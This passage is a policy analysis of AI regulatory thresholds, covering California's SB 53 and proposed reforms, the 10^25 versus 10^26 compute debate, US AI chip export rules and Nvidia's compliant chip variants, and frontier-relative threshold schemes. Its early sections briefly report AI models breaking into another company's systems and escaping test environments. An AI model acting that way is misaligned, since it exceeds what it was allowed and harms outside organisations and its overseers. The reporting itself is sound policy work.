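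A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company falls well short of that unless its effects are extraordinary. The fourth category comes closest, but it requires both deception and an increase in catastrophic risk. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

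The incident definition alone was therefore enough to cause the gap, whatever the models' training compute. Even if the threshold had been 10^25, OpenAI would not have had to file a report.

Two other pieces of evidence support this. OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. These amendments would change which stages of development and types of event the law covers, but not its compute threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, argues that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill had the same compute threshold, so if it would have covered the incident, it would have done so because of its broader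 duties.

SB 53 does require large developers to send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. Officials could learn about a type of danger from such an assessment, but not that a model had just broken into someone else's computers.

### What California's advisers recommend

On November 18, 2026, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report recommending ways to fix the law. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting emergency officials and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

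*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting each write its own. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also report more kinds of safety incident and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

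These proposals address the gap shown by the Hugging Face case. Testing during training would cover models before release, and wider reporting rules could cover a break-in that injured nobody. The July case was not isolated, since the governor's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

The proposed scope is a large change from September 2025, when legislators confined SB 53 to models above the compute threshold. Fourteen months later, the state's advisers wanted baseline standards for every AI developer. If California adopts that literally, a model's training compute will no longer determine whether its developer has any duties, and both kinds of under-coverage will matter less. Even a two-person company that adapts an open model for customer service would be covered, and its burden would depend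 on how demanding the baseline standards are.

A universal baseline doesn't remove the need for a threshold either. The announcement separately promises independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so somebody has to decide which models count as powerful. A mistake in that decision would be less serious than it is now, because a strong model below the threshold would still have to meet the baseline.

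### Is 10^25 too low?

The debate over federal law has focused on the compute threshold. On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks attacked it the next day in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St. reproduces in part. He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". He returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes summarises his argument that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a low threshold would protect established laboratories from competition.

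Alongside the December disclosure, McCandlish said Anthropic thinks the 10^26 threshold misses powerful models. He added that lowering it to 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic can't see its rivals' data, but it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If all of a rival's models are already above 10^26, the change would add none of them, but it would add many Claude models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, so its position has changed.

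McCandlish's point about the burden is only a partial answer to Sacks. Anthropic might have to report on the most additional models and still find the work easy, because it already employs people to test models and write safety reports. A startup that had no duties before may have fewer affected models but a much heavier burden for its size.

The two sides also compare against different training runs. Sacks uses leading runs of about 10^27, and McCandlish uses frontier models below 10^26. The table shows how much the result depends on this choice. The last column gives the number of H100 chips that could complete the leading run in 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

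| Size of leading runs | A threshold of 10^25 is | A threshold of 10^26 is | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (upper limit for most Claude models of 2026) | 1/10 of the frontier | equal to the frontier | 32,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 (estimate for Grok 4) | 1/50 | 1/5 | 160,000 |
| 10^27 (Sacks) | 1/100 | 1/10 | 320,000 |

If Sacks's figure is right, a threshold of 10^26 already leaves a generous margin below the frontier, and 10^25 leaves an excessive one. If Anthropic's figures are right, 10^26 leaves no margin and 10^25 leaves a sensible one.

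Little public information exists to settle this. Anthropic has given an upper limit on compute for most of its models from one year, and no figure for the strongest. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is half of what Sacks takes as typical. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, larger pre-training run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Runs of 10^27 operations may well be normal soon, or may already exist inside some companies, but there is no public evidence that leading models in general had reached that size by the end of 2026.

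Companies have recently been more open about another measure, pre-training loss. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Pachocki suggested that each laboratory could commit not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. These curves show how quickly the models improve, but outsiders can't use them to work out the number of operations.

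Sacks's claim about who can afford a run of 10^25 operations is better supported. Such a run takes about 3,200 H100 chips for 90 days, or nearly 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $14 million, twice the optimistic figure that Heim and Koessler gave in 2024. Universities would struggle to pay that, but a well-funded startup could. As prices fall, more startups will cross the threshold, which supports his use of the word "eventually".

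Whether they would have any duties depends on the rule's other test, the size of the developer. Anthropic's proposal, as McCandlish described it, applies the lower threshold to large developers. With a revenue test like California's $500 million, a startup could train a model using 10^25 or even 10^27 operations and have no duties until its revenue passed that level. Sacks's objection is therefore strong if the size test is weak or missing, and much weaker if the test is strict. But a strict test would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

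A law with a lower threshold can still be weak. While Sacks objected to how many developers the bill would cover, safety advocates criticized the same draft for how little it would let the government do about any of them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

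The European Commission should be better informed than either side, because developers have to notify it of models above 10^25 operations, and their technical documentation has to describe the computing they used. Anthropic has said that the lower American threshold would add more Claude models, which implies that some fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. California doesn't count those as frontier models, but European law presumes that they pose a systemic risk if Anthropic offers them in Europe.

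## How have limits on AI chips aged?

Limits on AI chips, like the computer limits of the 1990s, are meant to deny a capability to a rival. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China. The Commerce Department changed the formula a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips to comply with the first one. In January 2026 the department agreed to consider sales of chips up to about four times as fast as the original limit allowed.

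### TPP and performance density

Under the 2022 limit, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). It also had to reach a processing rate of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the number of bits in each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put the rule into force in stages between October 7 and October 21. Companies complained that the rule did not define an "operation", so two engineers could rate the same chip differently.

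The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this rate with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so it counts as two operations. If a chip handles several number formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

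Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just above 4,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the result is the same. Adjusted peak performance, which still applies to whole computers, excludes operations on numbers this short, which make up most of the work that AI chips do.

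The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. Only circuits made with three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.04.

The bureau wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer cut the A100's design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04. Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a density of at least 5.92 needs a licence once its TPP reaches 1,600, so the rule would cover both halves. It would not cover quarters, which would have a TPP of 1,248 each.

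| Rule | Chips covered | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing rate of 4,800 or more, and data exchange of 600 GB/s or more | Licence, normally refused |
| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| October 2023, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the bureau and waits up to 25 days |
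| January 2026 | Licensed chips with TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Licence, decided case by case |

The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to many other countries, because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. In the same rule, the bureau replied to one comment that it was keeping the limit on data exchange, but the new definition does not include that limit.

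### Chips that Nvidia built to fit

The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one feature. It reduced the A100's data transfer rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processing rate at 4,992, and sold the result in China as the A800. Nvidia also reduced the data transfer rate of the faster H100 and called that version the H800.

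The bureau found that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, although slower data exchange does matter because large models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly share results. A later case, described in a January 2026 letter from House Select Committee on China chair John Moolenaar and reported by MeriTalk, supports this finding. According to the letter, the Chinese company DeepSeek reached frontier capability with H800 chips by adapting its algorithms and software to them, with extensive technical help from Nvidia. Moolenaar was arguing for stricter controls, and Nvidia's help makes it harder to tell how much another company could have done with the same chips.

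When the 2023 rule dropped the data exchange limit, the A800 and H800 needed licences. Nvidia then designed the H20, this time switching off much of the processor. The table applies the formulas to the chips' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Feature that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s data exchange | Covered from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s data exchange | Free in 2022, covered from 2023 |
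| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s data exchange | Free in 2022, covered from 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Density of 2.9 | Below every 2023 limit |

The H20's TPP is 1.3 per cent below the level at which the lower tier would have covered it. Its density is low because Nvidia kept a large chip and disabled parts of it, and the disabled parts still count towards the area. The density measure, which was meant to catch small, efficient chips, therefore gave designers a reason to sell large chips with parts disabled.

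Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast, and neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. That speed matters when a model answers users, because the chip must read the model's parameters repeatedly to generate each answer. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, although the published formulas hadn't changed. In July it let sales resume. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reports that Moolenaar objected, saying that export controls should keep China's military from "leapfrogging ahead with U.S. hardware".

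Other products followed the same pattern. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists six chips that Nvidia made by disabling connections or processing cores, and says Intel did the same with versions of three of its own. Much of this under-coverage began within months of each rule, because Nvidia only had to make a slower version of a product it already sold to get below a limit. The computer limits of the 1990s usually took years to go out of date, because manufacturers had to wait for faster processors.

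### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

The 2023 rule also covered products that the government had less reason to control. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300. The 2022 rule did not cover it because it exchanges data with other chips slowly. To cover the A800, the bureau removed the condition on how fast a chip exchanges data with others, and the RTX 4090's TPP alone was then high enough for the rule to apply.

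The bureau exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, explaining that the new limits would otherwise "increasingly control" such chips in future. It required a notification instead of a full licence for gaming chips above 4,800. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, a version of the RTX 4090 for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

The exemption only delays the problem, because its ceiling on TPP is fixed. If the TPP of gaming cards grows by 30 per cent a year, a product line that starts at half the ceiling will reach it in under three years. The exemption also depends on how a company markets its chip, so two chips with a TPP of 3,000 and the same density can fall under different rules if one maker advertises to gamers and the other to data centres.

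The limits can also apply to general-purpose processors (CPUs), which run a computer's ordinary programs and usually leave AI calculations to specialised chips. Moving data between the two takes time, so designers have started to build AI circuits into the CPU itself. CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that some processors had already crossed the limits. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence for export to China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors fell into the notification tier.

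CSET infers that the bureau probably did not intend the AI chip rule to cover CPUs, because the rule's list of examples leaves them out while the list for a separate anti-terrorism control includes them. This evidence is indirect, and the bureau may have left CPUs out because it thought they would take longer to reach the limits. Either way, the rule covers any chip with the required performance.

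Calculating a CPU's TPP is also awkward, because manufacturers seldom publish its TOPS. CSET calculates it by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Suppose a processor has an area of 1,500 square millimetres and 64 cores, each performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle.

- At a boosted speed of 2.9 billion cycles a second, it performs about 380 trillion operations a second. Its TPP is about 3,040 and its density 2.0, so the exporter has to notify the bureau.
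- At a basic speed of 1.9 billion cycles, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density 1.3, so the exporter doesn't.

The bureau's instruction to use the highest rate theoretically possible favours using the boosted speed, as CSET generally does. But CSET says the bureau has not yet settled which speed to use for CPUs.

Exempting CPUs would reduce over-coverage, but it would partly undermine the purpose of the rule, because Chinese companies could use them to run existing models and free their scarce AI chips to train new ones. Keeping CPUs under control has drawbacks too. China provided 27 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2023, and CSET expects nervous Chinese customers to switch to domestic processors before they have to. It also thinks Intel and AMD could easily disable the AI circuits in versions for China, in which case the control would mostly lead to another set of cut-down chips.

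The 2022 rule's separate limit for whole supercomputers has also aged. It covers any system that can perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. A company told the bureau that this speed was not difficult to reach. About 1,500 H100 chips are enough, and a large AI data centre has many times more. Another company pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a smaller machine and quietly upgrade it, as buyers had done with half-empty servers in the 1990s.

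### The rule for the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and AMD could sell its MI325X there, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. Companies still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

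The bureau seems to have fitted these figures to the two products. The MI325X's TPP of about 20,900 is within half a per cent of the limit, and the H200's is about 15,800. Officials did the same in 2002, when they set a limit for computers to match a popular server. The second condition has changed with each rule, from data exchange in 2022 to density in 2023 and memory bandwidth in 2026. Each choice covered a feature that the previous rule had missed, but the most important test then no longer included the earlier conditions.

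The new policy has several conditions besides performance:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them.
- The total TPP sold to China may not exceed half of the total TPP of the same product sold for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment.
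- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely and keep out military users.

The limit on total TPP is a relative threshold, since every additional H200 sold to an American customer allows half an H200 to go to China. Earlier chip rules had no such limit on quantity, so a company could sell as many H20s as it liked without a licence.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips at the same time as it revised its export policy, using the same performance thresholds. If officials later adjust the thresholds to suit export policy, they will have to decide whether to change the tariff too.

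Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, defended the change in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." That is an argument for raising limits as chips improve, but the officials who wrote the 2022 rule deliberately chose a different approach.

### The case for a fixed limit

In September 2022, a few weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" over its rivals. The country had previously followed what he called a "sliding scale", which kept it only a couple of generations ahead, and he said this no longer suited the strategic environment.

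Under a sliding scale, the permitted chip speed rises with the frontier, so a rival receives part of every advance. Under a fixed limit, the chips a rival can import get no faster, so they fall further behind as the frontier advances, even if no one tightens the rule. The table compares the original processing limit of 4,800 with successive Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Announced | TPP | Limit as a share of the chip's TPP |
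|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 96% |
| H100 | 2022 | about 15,800 | 30% |
| B200 | 2024 | about 36,000 | 13% |

For Sullivan's purpose, the last column shows the policy working, though critics of an ageing limit could cite it as evidence that the limit no longer fits the market. The bureau agreed with Sullivan's reasoning in 2023, when it linked the controls to the speed of technological progress and to what that progress could do for weapons, surveillance and military planning. But it added that officials might need to reconsider fixed parameters over time.

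This argument applies best to data-centre chips. The bureau did not intend the ageing limit to cover gaming cards, and it wrote an exemption to keep them out. A fixed limit can therefore serve its purpose for one group of products while covering a growing number of products in another group that it was not meant to restrict.

This approach also works only while the rival cannot make equivalent chips. The bureau said it had chosen "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed and that China did not manufacture. As with the computer limits, refusing to sell China chips that it could make in quantity would do little to restrict its supply. One commenter made a similar point about allies, arguing that the United States would struggle to keep a large lead if it acted alone and drove customers to other suppliers.

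The 2026 rule has a more modest aim. Its conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States. The United States can achieve that with a much smaller lead than Sullivan wanted. The limit rose at least as much because of this change of goal as because of progress in chips.

Some members of Congress would rather write the limits into law, where officials could not change them so easily. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a bill in December 2025 that refers to specific performance thresholds, according to Congress.wiki's *SAFE CHIPS Act of 2025*. Congress.wiki's *AI OVERWATCH Act* describes a House bill that Brian Mast introduced the same month, which would use the government's technical measures as they stood on December 15, 2025. Congress would then have to pass another law to correct a mistake like the data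 exchange limit, which even the bureau needed a year to remove.

### Three ways to let the limit move

The simplest relative test is a return to the sliding scale. Officials could allow exports of American chips that are a set number of generations behind the best one, or of chips with up to a set fraction of its TPP. With the B200 as the best chip, a limit of one generation behind would allow the H200. A limit of half the B200's TPP would be 18,000, which would allow the H200 but not the MI325X. Officials can calculate either limit without any information about China.

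Moolenaar considers it a serious fault to set the limit on chip sales to China relative to the best American chip. In an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argues against selling China "our fourth best chip" or one with half the performance of the leader, because American chips are so far ahead that even an old one may be much better than anything made in China. Such a limit would also rise with American progress, so China would gain from every new Nvidia generation even if its own factories made no progress.

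The foreign availability test in the 1979 Export Administration Act avoids this by basing the limit on what the buyer could get elsewhere. The limit should be no lower than the performance of the best comparable product from a supplier outside the control, including a Chinese one, but the Act gave no figure for how much supply was enough. Part of the test survives in today's rules on restricted end uses. If an uncontrolled foreign product performs the same function, officials decide the application case by case. In 2023 a commenter asked for a similar policy on civilian sales wherever foreign substitutes were readily available "in both quantity and quality". The bureau promised only to keep reviewing its rules.

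Moolenaar's own proposal, the "rolling technical threshold", puts figures on quality and quantity. His letter suggested selling chips only marginally better than the best one China could produce at a commercially relevant scale. The US House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, which he introduced in April, turns this into a formula:

export limit ≤ 1.1 × P

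P is the performance of the most capable chip that China both designs and manufactures in volume. The volume must be enough to meet at least 25 per cent of annual demand for AI hardware among buyers from China and the other "countries of concern", such as Russia and Iran. If no chip qualifies, Commerce must refuse all applications.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence would measure processing power, data exchange and memory, and reset the limit at least once a year. They could not lower it from one year to the next unless the Secretary gave Congress a specific security reason. The bill would not require Commerce to approve sales below the limit.

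Under a second threshold, which limits quantity, Commerce would normally refuse a licence if the sale would raise the AI hardware available to countries of concern above 5 per cent of the American total. The letter had suggested 10 per cent for China alone. The count includes chips made in China, imported chips, and chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad. Moolenaar wanted such a cap to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". Clusters had got round the computer limits in the same way.

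Moolenaar argues in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) that American companies could keep competing in China without enabling breakthroughs that China could not make by itself. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* lists no co-sponsors and no action beyond the bill's introduction.

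### How good are Huawei's chips, and how many can it make?

Under a rolling threshold, whether an American chip exceeds the limit depends mostly on estimates of one Chinese company's chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C was China's leading AI chip in both quality and quantity when Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick. Analysts commonly credit it with about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 12,500, and a memory bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes a second. If the 910C qualified under the SCALE Act, the Act's limits would be a TPP of about 13,700 and a memory bandwidth of about 3,520 gigabytes a second.

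| Test | TPP limit | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fixed limit | 4,800 | Below | Above |
| January 2026 rule | 21,000 | Below | Below |
| Half of the B200 | 18,000 | Below | Below |
| SCALE Act, if the 910C qualifies | 13,700, plus a memory limit | Below on TPP, above on memory | Above on both |
| SCALE Act, if no Chinese chip qualifies | None | Refused | Refused |

Whether the H20 outperforms China's mass-produced chips depends on the measure. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* says that it does. That is right for memory bandwidth, where the H20 reaches about 4,000 gigabytes a second, but wrong for TPP, where the 910C is about five times as fast. A Chinese company may prefer the 910C on paper for training models, but the H20 for serving many users.

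Small errors in the estimates matter too. If Huawei's chip performed 900 trillion operations a second instead of 780 trillion, the TPP limit would rise to about 15,800, and the H200 would be almost exactly at the limit. Only the memory limit would then clearly exclude it. An intelligence agency could easily misjudge a foreign chip's speed by that much, particularly if it had to infer the speed from a few samples.

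Moolenaar's letter cites a US Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in China in 2025, while American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips. The projection is an upper limit for all Ascend models, so output of the 910C may have been lower. The comparison with 14 million is weaker, because that number comes from a think-tank paper that the letter dates to July 2024, and because a count of chips ignores differences in their speed.

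At 200,000 chips a year, Huawei would meet the 25 per cent test only if total demand were 800,000 or less. The bill does not specify whether to count chips or computing power, which could change the result. If buyers wanted 750,000 chips as fast as the H200, Huawei's output would be 27 per cent of demand by number of chips but only 21 per cent by total TPP. The export limit would be 13,700 chips if Commerce counted chips, but it would have to refuse all exports if it counted computing power. If Huawei doubled its production, it would meet the test by either measure.

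There is also evidence that the 910C's rated speed overstates its value. The letter cites a Financial Times report from August 2025 that DeepSeek, under pressure from the Chinese government, tried to train a new model on Huawei chips and gave up because of persistent technical problems. Moolenaar concludes that Chinese developers will have no real alternative to American chips for the foreseeable future. One failed project can't establish that. Training is the hardest use, since thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and Huawei's chips may still be good enough to run finished models. Huawei's software may also improve faster than its factories. Still, the report suggests that a limit based on the 910C's TPP would be too generous for training.

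Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, mentions that David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200, but the reason is unclear. If Chinese companies already had all the computing power they needed, that would suggest Huawei was stronger than Moolenaar believed. But the government may have discouraged purchases to guarantee Huawei a market, even if that slowed China's progress in AI, in which case the refusal is weak evidence about the quality of Huawei's chips. The refusal still weakens the argument, made by both Moolenaar and the Trump administration, that selling China somewhat better chips will keep it dependent on American technology.

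Outsiders may find it hard to check the government's estimate. The SCALE Act would require Commerce to publish its performance measures, but Commerce could put sensitive information in a classified annex. If officials overestimated the performance of Huawei's chip in the first year, the rule against lowering the limit would normally keep the error in place.

The two parts of the SCALE Act could work against each other. One of its stated aims is to replace Chinese chips with American ones in China. If that succeeded and Huawei cut production to less than a quarter of demand, no Chinese chip would qualify. Commerce would then have to refuse all American sales, and Huawei would regain its customers.

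## How can a threshold be tied to the frontier, and does it stay steady?

A relative limit on chip exports depends on an estimate of the best chip a rival can make. AI models are usually compared with the most advanced models, which could mean the largest training run, the ten largest, or the best model that anyone can download. The rule's drafters must choose the reference point, how far from it to set the threshold, how often to reset the threshold, and who does the measuring.

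### Four choices

A reference point can be one model, a group of models or a statistic. One model is the simplest choice, but it lets a single company move the threshold for everyone. Researchers who study the frontier generally use a group. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. A percentage cutoff would have depended too much on models far from the frontier. If a rule covers the top tenth of a database of 100 models, adding 100 small models raises the number covered from ten to 20, even though the models at the top are the same.

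The distance between the threshold and the frontier is usually expressed as a fraction or a number of orders of magnitude. It also determines how long a record-setting model stays above the threshold. The table assumes that frontier training compute grows fivefold per year, as Epoch AI estimates.

| Distance from the largest run | Line as a share of that run | Time until the line passes a record-setting model |
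|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | about 1/3 | 9 months |
| One order | 1/10 | 17 months |
| One and a half orders | about 1/32 | 26 months |

If officials reset the threshold once a year, it is too low by a factor of five just before each reset. With quarterly resets, it is never too low by more than a factor of about 1.5, but developers have less time to plan. The drafter also has to decide what happens to a covered model once the threshold rises above it. The duties could lapse, or the rule could compare each model with the frontier only on its release date and cover it permanently if it qualifies. With permanent coverage, the list of covered models grows every year, as it does under a fixed threshold, though usually more slowly.

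A frontier-relative threshold is harder to measure than a fixed one, because the regulator needs to know about the leader's model as well as the developer's own. When Epoch AI used test scores to estimate the compute of models whose actual compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. Such an error affects only one model under a fixed threshold, but if that model is the reference point for a relative threshold, the error changes the threshold for every developer.

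### Five schemes on one list

The most direct scheme covers every model trained with at least a set fraction of the largest training run's compute. A ranking rule instead covers the top N models or developers, so the regulator knows in advance how many will be covered. It can also separate models or developers that are nearly equal. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra tied for fifth place at an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, so a top-five rule would have had to leave one of them out.

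A scheduled increase raises the threshold by a set percentage each year, as Japan did for its supercomputer purchases. Nobody has to measure the frontier once the schedule is in place, but the threshold follows a forecast of the frontier instead of the frontier itself.

A fourth scheme exempts any model no stronger than the best openly released model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. As with foreign availability in export controls, a government gains little by restricting a model if a rival can get an equally good one for free.

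The last scheme uses a capability index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its index borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C and each test has a difficulty D. The expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A fixed score on such an index is an absolute threshold. It becomes relative if the rule covers models within a set number of points of the best.

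To compare the schemes, take ten invented models. Six exist in the first year and four more come out in the second.

| Model | Year of release | Training compute | Index score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 149 | Closed |
| B | 1 | 9 × 10^25 | 146 | Closed |
| C | 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 150 | Closed |
| D | 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 140 | Open |
| E | 1 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 132 | Closed |
| F | 1 | 5 × 10^24 | 125 | Open |
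| G | 2 | 10^27 | 165 | Closed |
| H | 2 | 3 × 10^26 | 160 | Closed |
| I | 2 | 8 × 10^25 | 163 | Closed |
| J | 2 | 7 × 10^25 | 154 | Open |

Officials reset each threshold once a year, and the duties that apply to a model end if the threshold rises above it. The scheduled threshold starts at 2 × 10^25 and triples every year.

| Scheme | Line in year 1 | Covered in year 1 | Line in year 2 | Covered in year 2 |
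|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the largest run | 2 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D | 10^26 | A, G, H |
| The four largest runs | – | A, B, C, D | – | A, B, G, H |
| Scheduled increase | 2 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D | 6 × 10^25 | A, B, G, H, I, J |
| Stronger than the best open model | Above 140 | A, B, C | Above 154 | G, H, I |
| Within 14 points of the best score | 136 | A, B, C, D | 151 | G, H, I, J |
| For comparison: fixed at 10^25 | 10^25 | A, B, C, D, E | 10^25 | All except F |

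In the first year, the five relative schemes cover almost the same models. In the second, only models G and H are covered by all five. The scheduled threshold covers six models because the largest training run grew fivefold, while the schedule allowed for threefold growth.

The schemes differ more on models A and I. In year 2, A is weaker than J, which anyone can download, but all three compute-based schemes cover A because it took a lot of compute. Model I has the second-best score of the ten, but neither the fraction nor the rank covers it. Both score-based schemes correctly cover I and leave out A.

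However, the index has practical drawbacks. Like any capability test, it comes too late for precautions during training. A model also needs results on at least four tests to get a score, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's score, and with it the model's legal status, may change even though the model hasn't. The line can also move quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the earlier trend predicted. Under the 14-point rule, the line would now be 160, which is behind the record by about one year's progress at the recent rate.

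### Relative definitions in existing policy

Governments have already used relative definitions, mostly without specifying all four choices. The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk rules to models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". The definition does not specify the size of this reference group, a numerical distance from it, or a date for resetting the comparison.

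The presumption at 10^25 operations fills this gap, but that number stays fixed until the Commission amends it, while the definition it stands in for changes as the most advanced models improve. GPT-4, from 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The model no longer matches the most advanced ones, but the presumption still applies to it unless OpenAI rebuts that presumption. For a model below the threshold, the Commission can consider seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data and test results, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI.

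In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and other released models as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore covered no existing model when the companies signed, and would not have covered a later model that only equalled GPT-4.

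Read literally, that wording makes coverage depend on the order of release. If the four new models in the invented example come out in the order J, H, I, G, the commitments apply to all four, because each is stronger than everything before it. If G comes out first, the commitments apply only to G, even though H, I and J have not changed. Setting the threshold slightly below the frontier would remove most of this effect.

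The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 combined a fixed threshold with a relative exemption. It controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those weaker than the best open-weight model. The exemption could only remove models from control, so the rule would not have covered a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however strong it was. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

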